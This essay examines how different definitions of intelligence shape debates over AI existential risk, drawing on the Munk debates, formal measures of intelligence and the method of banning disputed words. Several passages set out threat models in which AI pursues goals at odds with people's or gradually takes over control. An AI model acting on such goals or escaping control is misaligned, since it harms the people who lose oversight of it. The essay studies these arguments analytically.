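# What "intelligence" means in debates about AI risk, and how differing meanings lead researchers to talk past each other

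## Why the word intelligence matters in arguments about AI risk

Some of the most respected scientists in artificial intelligence (AI) think it poses an existential risk, while others with the same training, and in some cases the same prizes, call the idea science fiction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including futures in which people survive but never again make any important decisions.

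Both sides of the debate over AI risk make claims about how intelligent machines are now, how intelligent they will become, and what a very intelligent machine would do. But people use "intelligence" to mean different things, such as skill at getting results, whatever the results are, or understanding, good judgement, or the range of things a mind can learn. Two experts who disagree about whether machines will soon be "more intelligent than us" may be making opposite forecasts, or they may be describing the same forecast differently. A listener who cannot tell which has little basis for deciding whom to believe.

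Policy arguments also depend on what "intelligence" means. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, voiced concern that AI might become uncontrollable, and the American industry began to debate slowing development. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, replied in Seoul on 12 October that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). Whether that is a good reply depends on what "smart enough" means and which abilities it refers to.

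### The risk argument in four steps

The argument LeCun was rejecting is old and short. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, gave it in conversational form in June 2023, in one of a set of interviews published by The Hub, a Canadian outlet. Tegmark traced the idea to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951, on Tegmark's telling, thought it most likely that people would gradually lose control to machines. Laid out plainly, it goes like this:

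1. People may build machines far more intelligent than themselves.
2. Intelligence gives power.
3. The machines' goals may not be ours.
4. People could then lose control of the machines, and of their own future.

The argument includes no date or probability, so someone can accept all four steps and still think the danger is remote. But each step relies on the word "intelligent", so its meaning depends on how that word is defined.

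The usual name for the machines in step one is superintelligence, which means AI far better than people at nearly everything that takes thought. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, but there is no generally agreed definition, so it helps to ask whose definition a speaker is using. Speakers also switch between the two ideas. When Rudyard Griffiths, who conducted the interviews for The Hub, asked LeCun about AGI, LeCun responded by discussing a machine better than people, saying it would not just emerge because engineers would have to build it explicitly to have "superior intelligence".

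Even comparing AI with animals is difficult. Griffiths reminded Tegmark that LeCun had publicly put current AI at the level of a rat's brain. Tegmark replied that GPT-4 could translate English into Chinese and turn a lullaby into a sonnet, which rats cannot do. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason and act. Both men could be right. A rat finds food and avoids cats in a physical world that GPT-4 knew only indirectly, while GPT-4 handled language, which no rat does. Researchers often try to settle such questions with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that they use to score AI systems, but the result depends on which items it includes. GPT-4 would score far above a rat on translation and below it on getting around a cluttered room.

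If intelligence is the ability to bring about the outcomes one pursues, step two is close to true by definition, because whatever has more of it gets its way more often, and that is most of what people mean by power. If intelligence is what examinations measure, step two is an empirical claim with mixed evidence. LeCun told The Hub that the smartest people are not generally the ones who want to lead, citing international politics. A commenter on von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, countered that the smartest people may not be in charge, but the smartest species is. The comparison between species is more relevant because step two concerns machines that differ from people by a wide margin, while politicians differ from one another by a small one. LeCun's remark is also about who *wants* power, whereas step two is about who could get it, so one can accept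 both.

Step three raises the question of whether having good goals is part of being intelligent. If intelligence is skill at reaching any goal, then being highly intelligent doesn't guarantee having decent goals. But if intelligence includes understanding what people want and why, a brilliant machine bent on something disastrous sounds almost like a contradiction, and step three looks much weaker, even though only the definition has changed.

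"Ours" is also ambiguous. Tegmark described three routes to catastrophe, and only one of them, a rogue AI that relentlessly pursues a goal at odds with human goals, fits step three as it stands. On the second route, the machine perfectly obeys an owner who wants to kill as many people as possible, so it shares its owner's goals but not humanity's.

Tegmark's third route shows how much step four can depend on a definition. Superhuman AI, he said, is "by definition" better than people at all jobs and other economic activity. Companies with AI chief executives, armies with AI generals and countries with AI governments would therefore outcompete those without them. People would hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody needed them and they controlled nothing. The competitive pressure is plausible, but the conclusion that people become useless follows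 only if "superhuman" means better at everything. Someone who calls an AI superhuman because it beats every mathematician and programmer can still doubt that it could run a ministry, let alone manage without people.

LeCun's remark in Seoul also leaves a gap, because he spoke of present AI and step one is about machines that people may build later. His separate answer about the future was that AI improves gradually and across many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, and that with proper safety standards the work is safer than building jet aircraft. That answer does not depend on how clever today's systems are, so it should be judged separately.

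### LeCun and Mitchell

Yann LeCun is known for his work on convolutional neural networks, a design behind much of computer vision. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both of whom now warn about AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until he announced in late 2025 that he was leaving to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, where he is executive chairman. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wants to build "world models", systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan complex actions instead of just predicting the next word. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported from a conference in July that he considers LLMs a dead end. In October, Forlini (2026) quoted him as having "zero concerns" about human extinction.

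LeCun's lack of worry rests partly on his judgement about what LLMs lack, which in turn depends on what he counts as intelligence. In 2023 he told The Hub that LLMs would be "intrinsically unsafe" if making them larger were enough to reach human-level intelligence. He thought it was not enough because essential components were missing, and he bet that LLMs of the current type would disappear within five years. The bet runs until mid-2028, and LLMs show no sign of disappearing. He now runs a company that profits if he is right, though he held the view before the company existed. In Seoul he said that current AI mostly replays knowledge people have already built up, but he made a large exception for mathematics and software development.

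Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre in New Mexico, approaches the subject differently. She studies analogy and abstraction in people and machines, including how a mind recognises that two situations are alike underneath and applies what it learned from the first to the second. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* lists genetic algorithms and cellular automata among her other fields. She also wrote a book for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). Someone with this background will tend to ask whether a system has grasped an idea, and won't be convinced by a correct answer alone.

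### Two public debates

Mitchell and LeCun have both argued their case at the Munk Debates, a Toronto series on large public questions. Mitchell went first, in an early 2021 podcast episode, against Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned that AI could escape human control. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the motion was that the pursuit of "true AI" is one of "the great existential risks of our time". Russell argued for the motion and Mitchell against it.

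The phrase "true AI" invited a dispute over what counts as truly intelligent, and the organisers' summary in Munk Debates' *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate* made one more likely. It described the worried side as expecting machines with an IQ far above the human level and no off switch, and the critics as saying that AI is nowhere near the human talent for understanding and generalisation. These are different measures of intelligence, and a machine could do very well on one and badly on the other. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a good part of the episode was about what "intelligent" means.

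The second debate took place on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Tegmark and Bengio argued for the motion, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Tegmark had helped lead a public call that spring for a pause in AI development. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of the AI institute Mila, is one of the two researchers who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, so a lack of technical knowledge on one side does not explain the disagreement.

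Before the speeches, 67 percent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 percent against, and 92 percent said the debate might change their minds. The voting system in the hall failed for the closing vote, so the organisers emailed ballots afterwards. Von Wendt, who wrote openly as a supporter of Tegmark and Bengio, first reported the result as 61 to 39. A reader then copied the organisers' updated tally beneath the post, which was 64 percent for and 36 percent against. That matches the result in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), a swing of three points away from the motion. Global Nerdy put the swing at four points, and rounding probably explains the difference.

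LeCun and Mitchell won because a Munk debate goes to the side that gains votes, although nearly two thirds of those voting still backed the motion. The result is weak evidence of who argued better. Von Wendt pointed out that nobody outside the organisation knew how many people had answered the email, and a change in who voted could account for the three-point swing. Munk Debates (2023) announced a few days later that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing cannot show that, because more people may have switched in both directions and cancelled each other out.

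The 2023 motion dropped the phrase "true AI" without replacing it, and did not specify a level of intelligence, a kind of system or a date. If one audience member was thinking of ChatGPT and another of a superintelligence at the end of the century, they were voting on different questions.

LeCun and Mitchell were allies that night. Their main disagreement is with Tegmark, Bengio and Russell, who warn of the risk, but they also disagree, less obviously, with each other. LeCun expects engineers to build machines more intelligent than people, step by step, and to make them safe. Mitchell, according to von Wendt's summary, does not expect such machines in the foreseeable future. Von Wendt suspected that this mismatch had helped them by making LeCun look like the moderate on the stage, but called this highly speculative.

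## Finding out what each speaker means by intelligence

The first step in an argument about intelligent machines is to write down what each speaker means by "intelligence", before judging who is right. Some speakers will define it when asked. For the rest, the best evidence is the examples they choose. In their exchange about the rat, Tegmark was counting skill with language as intelligence, while LeCun was presumably counting skill in the physical world.

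Most of the definitions in use can be sorted by asking whether intelligence means being able to do tasks or being able to learn them, and which tasks count. Both questions come from a map of AGI definitions in a paper that LeCun co-wrote, mainly to propose a replacement for the term "AGI". The Decoder reproduces the map in *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*.

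In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, traced the first question to two founders of the field. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". John McCarthy, in a later researcher's paraphrase, wanted machines to do tasks they "have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". A chess program meets Minsky's standard but not McCarthy's. A person who plays chess well meets both, because they must have used some general ability to learn the game. This is why a chess title is good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence of it in a machine.

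Five definitions come up often. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave the broadest in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Chollet proposed his own in 2019. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in one line. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their "levels of AGI" in 2023. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition, a list of human mental abilities.

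| Definition | Doing or learning? | Which tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Doing, in surroundings the system must first work out | Everything a computer could simulate, with simple cases counting most |
| Chollet | Learning | Whatever range of tasks the tester chooses and states |
| OpenAI charter | Doing | Most economically valuable work |
| Morris and colleagues | Doing, with learning new skills as one of the tasks | Non-physical tasks of real-world value, with no fixed list |
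| Hendrycks and colleagues | Doing, with storing new memories as one of ten abilities | Mental abilities that human intelligence tests cover |

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter began by looking for common features in ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists. All ten described an individual dealing with its surroundings, most implied a goal, and most implied that the surroundings would hold surprises. Legg and Hutter summarized intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A plainer name is goal-achieving ability, meaning how well a system brings about the outcomes it pursues, whether good or bad. This definition separates intelligence from goals, though Mitchell doubts that the two can be separated so cleanly.

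They then turned the sentence into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- **π** (pi) is the agent, meaning the system under test. It can be anything that chooses its next action from what has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. The rewards set the goal.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
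- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of that environment in the final score. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Σ** (sigma) means adding up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the total, the agent's "universal intelligence".

In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. V will be higher for an agent that notices sooner, so this measure of how well an agent performs also partly reflects how quickly it learns.

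Legg and Hutter weighted the environments because there are infinitely many, which makes a plain average impossible. They justified their particular weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers but gives 58, which intelligence tests count as wrong.

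A toy case with three environments and two agents shows what the weights do.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's score | B's score | A, weighted | B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.253 | 0.228 |

Agent A has the higher weighted score, 0.253 to 0.228, but a plain average puts B ahead, 0.7 to 0.4. B is good at two of the three environments, while A is very good at the simplest one, which counts eight times as much as the most complex. Two people who agree on every score in the table could still disagree about which agent is more intelligent if they weight the environments differently.

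The choice of weights is open to argument. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A more technical problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expected the difference to be small for any reasonable language. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter co-wrote, proves that with a badly chosen language the theoretically perfect agent can score close to the minimum, while any computable agent can score close to the maximum. In the toy case, a language that takes 5 bits to describe environment 1 and 2 bits to describe environment 3 is enough for B to win by 0.338 to 0.078.

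Some of the formula's results may also surprise people who use "intelligence" in the everyday sense. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have worked. They were not sure how people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses, and they said some learning algorithms might not score far below people.

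### Chollet's measure

None of these scores depends on how A and B came by their skills. For Chollet that is the main thing wrong with measuring skill alone, because developers can "buy" almost any level of it with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the details, each task contributes

skill × generalisation ÷ (priors + experience)

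to the total. Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Generalisation is how far the test differs from anything the system practised or had built into it, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a system that starts with the answers gets nothing. Priors are the useful knowledge it had at the start, and experience is the useful new information it took in while practising. The tester averages over a stated range of tasks, giving more weight to those that matter more. A tester who wants to measure human-like intelligence would give no weight to tasks that mean nothing to people.

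Suppose agent A needed one unit of practice in each environment to reach its scores, and B needed four. If we assume for simplicity that the environments are equally valuable and equally novel, and count any built-in knowledge as practice, Chollet's measure reduces to average skill divided by practice. That gives 0.4 for A and 0.7 ÷ 4 = 0.175 for B, so A ranks higher because it learns faster, even though B has the higher average skill. If A needed four units and B needed one, B would score 0.7 and A would score 0.1, the reverse of Legg and Hutter's ranking. B ranks higher as long as it needed less than 1.75 times as much practice as A.

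Chollet also distinguished a learning system from what it produces. If a training procedure produces a network that plays a game, he counts the procedure as the intelligent system and the network as its product. On a strict reading, the question of how intelligent an LLM is would partly be about its developer's training methods. The distinction is less clear for LLMs that learn new rules in the middle of a task, an ability that the ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet started in 2019, are meant to measure.

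The third version of the test puts systems into unfamiliar game-like environments and scores them on how many moves they need to solve each one on first contact, compared with people (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Earlier in 2026, the best models scored only 0.43 and 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7 percent with software that let it carry notes forward, and 99.9 percent with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests.

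By that test, Astra learns new environments very efficiently. But the test counts only moves within the new environment. Chollet's formula also includes priors in the denominator, and for an LLM those priors are everything it learned in training. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, was referring to this when he told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system should not have to devour the entire internet. Someone who shares that view can accept the test result and still say Astra learns inefficiently. Cost efficiency is a separate measure, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that it differed by a factor of more than a thousand between systems with similar accuracy on ARC tasks.

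Chollet presented his definition as useful for research, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is not by Chollet, similarly argues that efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence, but that the everyday concept is too broad to reduce to it.

### Definitions of AGI by work and by level

OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not depend on learning, so it would include a machine built with every skill already in place and exclude a brilliant learner that had not yet learned a trade. It is unclear whether "most" refers to occupations, hours worked or wages paid. It also matters whether the total includes jobs such as nursing and plumbing,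 because the system would then need a body.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered a financial test, whether an AI could generate $100 billion in profit. This is easy to check, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions before writing their own. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they define AGI by what a system can do rather than how it works inside, so AGI need not be conscious. It also need not be deployed, since law or safety might prevent that. Morris's team graded performance in six steps (no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman) and separately marked each system as narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives the grades as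 percentiles, with a virtuoso system performing at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults and a superhuman one outperforming everyone.

Grades have an advantage over a single threshold, because two people who disagree about "AGI" can still agree that a system is expert at one thing and emerging at another. The weak point is generality. Scientific American noted that Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general, or how to establish the human comparison. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that breadth comes in degrees too, and proposed five levels of it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) places the DeepMind scheme among definitions whose aims only seem neutral, and somebody does have to decide which tasks are valuable and to whom. Google DeepMind's later *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) goes further towards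 naming abilities, with a taxonomy of the parts of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

### Ten human abilities

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues matters for the risk debate partly because its 33 authors include Tegmark and Bengio, the two speakers who argued in Toronto that AI is an existential threat, as well as Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims made for LLMs. By their definition, a system counts as AGI if it has at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning both breadth and depth of skill.

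To make that testable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. They took ten broad abilities, adapted the kinds of tests psychologists give people, and made each ability worth ten points out of a hundred.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
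| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning with new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The column for GPT-5 shows jagged abilities, a mix of very strong and very weak skills unlike a person's. The model gets full marks in mathematics and writing but cannot remember yesterday's conversation. Developers partly compensate by letting a model reread huge amounts of text each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this workaround will not be enough for tasks lasting weeks. They also warn against relying on the total score, because a system could score 90 and still have no lasting memory, which they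 compare to amnesia.

The total depends heavily on choices that another group could reasonably make differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory is fixed, but testers choose the weights and how to adapt human tests to machines. Bodily skill is the biggest omission. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out, though one standard version of the psychological theory includes them. By contrast, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its measure of generality. If GPT-5's score of 57 were used for the cognitive half of such a measure and its bodily score were zero, its total would fall to 28.5.

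The scores are also old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project site still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, which appeared in November, still used the original table. The 57 percent figure therefore describes a model from 2025, not GPT-6 Astra or its rivals. The definition is a list of tasks that anyone may grade, so others could produce an up-to-date score.

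The same paper also lists related terms, including "replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. Tegmark meant something close to this in 2023 when he described a superhuman AI that was "by definition" better at all jobs. Replacement AI has to meet a much higher standard than AGI under the definition he later signed, so an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

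### Definitions that shift during an argument

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" has had several meanings in under thirty years. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military automation, and hardly anyone noticed. A few years later Legg independently suggested it to a group of researchers who needed a book title. They felt that "AI" had come to cover everything from chess programs to spam filters, and wanted a name for the field's original ambition.

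That ambition included physical tasks. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes an early sense in which the machine could do any task a person could, such as making coffee or fixing a car. When robots failed to keep pace, the definition shrank to what a person can do at a computer, and later to the economically valuable part of that. Mitchell likewise told Scientific American that common definitions dropped the physical world once it was clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

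The bar for AGI has risen in another respect. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in September 2026 that many people who talk about AGI now mean superintelligence, while others are asking whether the machine is conscious. He distinguishes how broad a system's abilities are from how strong they are. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. On that basis, he and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Musser concluded that AGI came years ago by some older definitions, but that today's systems still lack essential faculties by others.

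OpenAI used several of these meanings in one press briefing when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. When a reporter asked if this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had under the company's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. Brockman's reply also left no way to check his original claim, which could have been tested against the definition in OpenAI's charter.

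Continued argument about whether a machine has crossed the line does not show that it hasn't, because people who use different definitions will go on disagreeing about any machine that meets some and fails others. Huxiu drew the opposite conclusion from the launch, reasoning that people would have stopped arguing if a machine had really crossed the line. Yet the same article lists four incompatible definitions, from OpenAI, Chollet, DeepMind and Anthropic.

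Changing what counts as intelligence can be an honest correction. Critics of AI have a reputation for moving the goalposts, admiring chess until a computer plays it well and then saying that chess was never real thinking. Chollet partly defends them. They took skill at chess as a sign of the ability to learn, which it had always been in people, until the computer showed that a machine could play well without that ability. The critics were finding out what they had meant all along. One way to tell an honest correction from an evasion is to ask a speaker, before the next result comes in, what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent, and to record the answer with its date.

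### Definitions nobody can test

Legg and Hutter's measure is precisely defined, but no computer can calculate it, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes an environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on an approximation and acknowledged that building a practical test is not straightforward.

Legg and Hutter defended their definition well by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, but nobody can check for every possible pattern, so they test for many and treat the result as provisional. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed. Likewise, if researchers defined intelligence as passing a particular set of benchmarks, someone could build an unintelligent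 system that passed. Researchers can still use an ideal they can only approximate to judge which tests are better than others.

A "spiritual concept" offers no such guidance, since no observation counts for or against it. The DeepMind levels are in between, because they become testable once somebody supplies the tasks. That may be good enough for research, but lawmakers need the missing parts filled in. Some governments refer to AGI in their policies, and the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all definitions of AGI is "simply impossible".

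### "Human-level", but which humans?

Whether a system counts as average or superhuman depends on which people it is compared with. OpenAI's charter mentions only "humans" and doesn't specify which ones. Morris and colleagues compare emerging AGI with an unskilled person and the higher grades with skilled adults, and the gap between the two can be very large. A system that matched the average professional translator from Finnish to Korean would be better at the job than nearly everyone alive, because very few people can translate between those languages at all.

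Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a "well-educated adult", a more demanding standard than it sounds. They explain that a score of 100 represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered all the tested abilities, and that "well-educated" doesn't mean having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably score below 100.

Even a single benchmark can involve more than one human standard. ARC Prize describes the environments in ARC-AGI-3 as 100 percent solvable by people. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this means that at least two participants beat each environment, after the designers had dropped or revised those that proved too hard. No one person need have beaten them all. But when ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than a human on 96 percent of levels, the human is the median person tested. A model could easily beat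 that standard and still need more moves than the best person tested.

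## Testing whether a dispute is only about the word

The second step is to stop using the word "intelligence" and see whether the speakers still disagree. If they don't, their dispute was verbal, meaning that it disappears once they agree on what a word means. Any disagreement that remains is usually clearer than the original one.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. They all know exactly how the man and the squirrel moved, so they have nothing left to argue about once James separates the two meanings.

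### Chalmers's method

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), turned this into a general method. He calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about what some word means and the rest of their disagreement arises wholly from that. This can be hard to detect, because people often can't define the words they use. His test therefore doesn't ask for definitions:

1. Ban the word.
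2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, settling the new sentence should settle the old one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, it was.
4. If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, ban that one too and repeat.

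People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. In a dispute about whether Pluto is a planet, people will struggle to find a similar disagreement that remains without the word "planet". They might disagree about who heads the astronomical society that rules on such matters, but Chalmers excludes such disagreements because they affect the Pluto dispute only through what "planet" means.

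He calls his shortcut for questions of the form "What is X?" the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says that freedom is being able to do what one wants, and another says that it is being the ultimate source of one's choices. He would call these freedom-1 and freedom-2, and ban plain "freedom". If they then disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, they have a real dispute. If they agree on everything about both, they differ only over which one to call "freedom". *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests something similar for intelligence, with a separate labelled term for each facet.

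At least one dispute in AI research was mostly about wording. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early version of GPT-4, and others objected. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Without that phrase, they would have had little to argue about.

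The test's result applies to a particular pair of speakers, because the same sentence can be a verbal dispute between two people and a factual one between two others. Many disputes mix a verbal disagreement with a real one. The test can also fail for very basic words. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English.

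### Yudkowsky's stricter version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had described a similar method in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). The name comes from a party game in which a player must get a partner to say "baseball" without using words such as "bat" or "hit". His example is the old question of whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. One person means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience of hearing. Both can say what they mean without the word "sound".

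Yudkowsky also bans short synonyms and invented replacement words. He tells people to describe what an observer would see and what goes on inside the thing. That rule counts against labels like freedom-1, which are only as clear as their definitions.

Chalmers ran into this problem himself in a 2009 talk on the singularity, the idea that machines able to design better machines will set off a runaway increase in intelligence. Rationally Speaking (2009), a philosophy blog, reports that several audience members objected that intelligence is hard to define and harder to measure. Chalmers replied that his argument needed only some quantity "G", connected to a set of cognitive capacities. The blogger complained that Chalmers had not specified G, the capacities, or the connection between them. The complaint is fair, since replacing "intelligence" with "G" removes the word without adding any information.

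A better restatement can be drawn from the argument's source, a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good that Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity*. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, but the next step of his argument uses only one such activity, designing machines. Without the word "intelligence", the claim is that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one that is better still. This claim is narrower and easier to check than the original, and it needs no general measure of intelligence.

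Banning a word can also expose a false agreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether AI would arrive within thirty years, and would congratulate themselves on their consensus. If they were then asked to describe what they expect to see without using the term "AI", they might describe quite different things.

### The 2021 debate without the word

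The podcast debate between Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell is a good test case because much of it was about what "intelligent" means. Russell was worried about machines with fixed objectives. According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body on whose council Mitchell sat, he compared them to King Midas, who turned everything he touched to gold, including his food and his family. Similarly, an AI built to maximise clicks on a web page has no reason to take anything else into account.

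Mitchell asked the audience to imagine a general-purpose AI that uses all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task. She said it would be a mistake to call this machine superhumanly intelligent, because it would lack common sense that even people have. In her view, a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when their instructions are incomplete. Russell answered that powerful systems could pursue harmful goals as well as helpful ones (the orthogonality thesis), and that it is very hard to write down what people mean by "good" as a single objective.

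Alex Flint, an independent researcher, analysed the debate later that year by avoiding the word "intelligent". He thought Russell used it to mean the capacity to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many different goals, which is close to goal-achieving ability. He thought Mitchell meant something like friendliness or helpfulness, as when people call a dog intelligent because it responds so well to them. Flint normally used the word as Russell did, but he acknowledged that Mitchell's usage might be closer to everyday English.

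Without the word, their claims come out roughly like this:

- **Russell:** People may build machines that can steer events towards almost any goal. If the goal leaves out things that people care about, the result could be catastrophic.
- **Mitchell:** A machine that wrecks the world to finish an errand has not understood what the person who sent it wanted.

Both can be true of the same machine. It remains unclear whether anyone could build a machine with the ability Russell described but without the understanding Mitchell described, and whether it would be dangerous. Flint did not think the two had shown any real disagreement about this, and he wished they had debated it directly.

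### Was the debate only about the word?

Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal means saying it should end. A wrong diagnosis can therefore shut down a real argument, so Flint's diagnosis is worth checking.

The idea that the dispute is only about the word accounts very well for some of what the speakers said. Mitchell's remark that a machine would not deserve to be called truly intelligent is about the name. Russell also fits this reading. In McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, an interview about making AI benefit humanity, he says he would begin by abandoning the idea of creating "intelligent" machines altogether. That makes sense only if a machine can be intelligent, as he uses the word, without being good for people.

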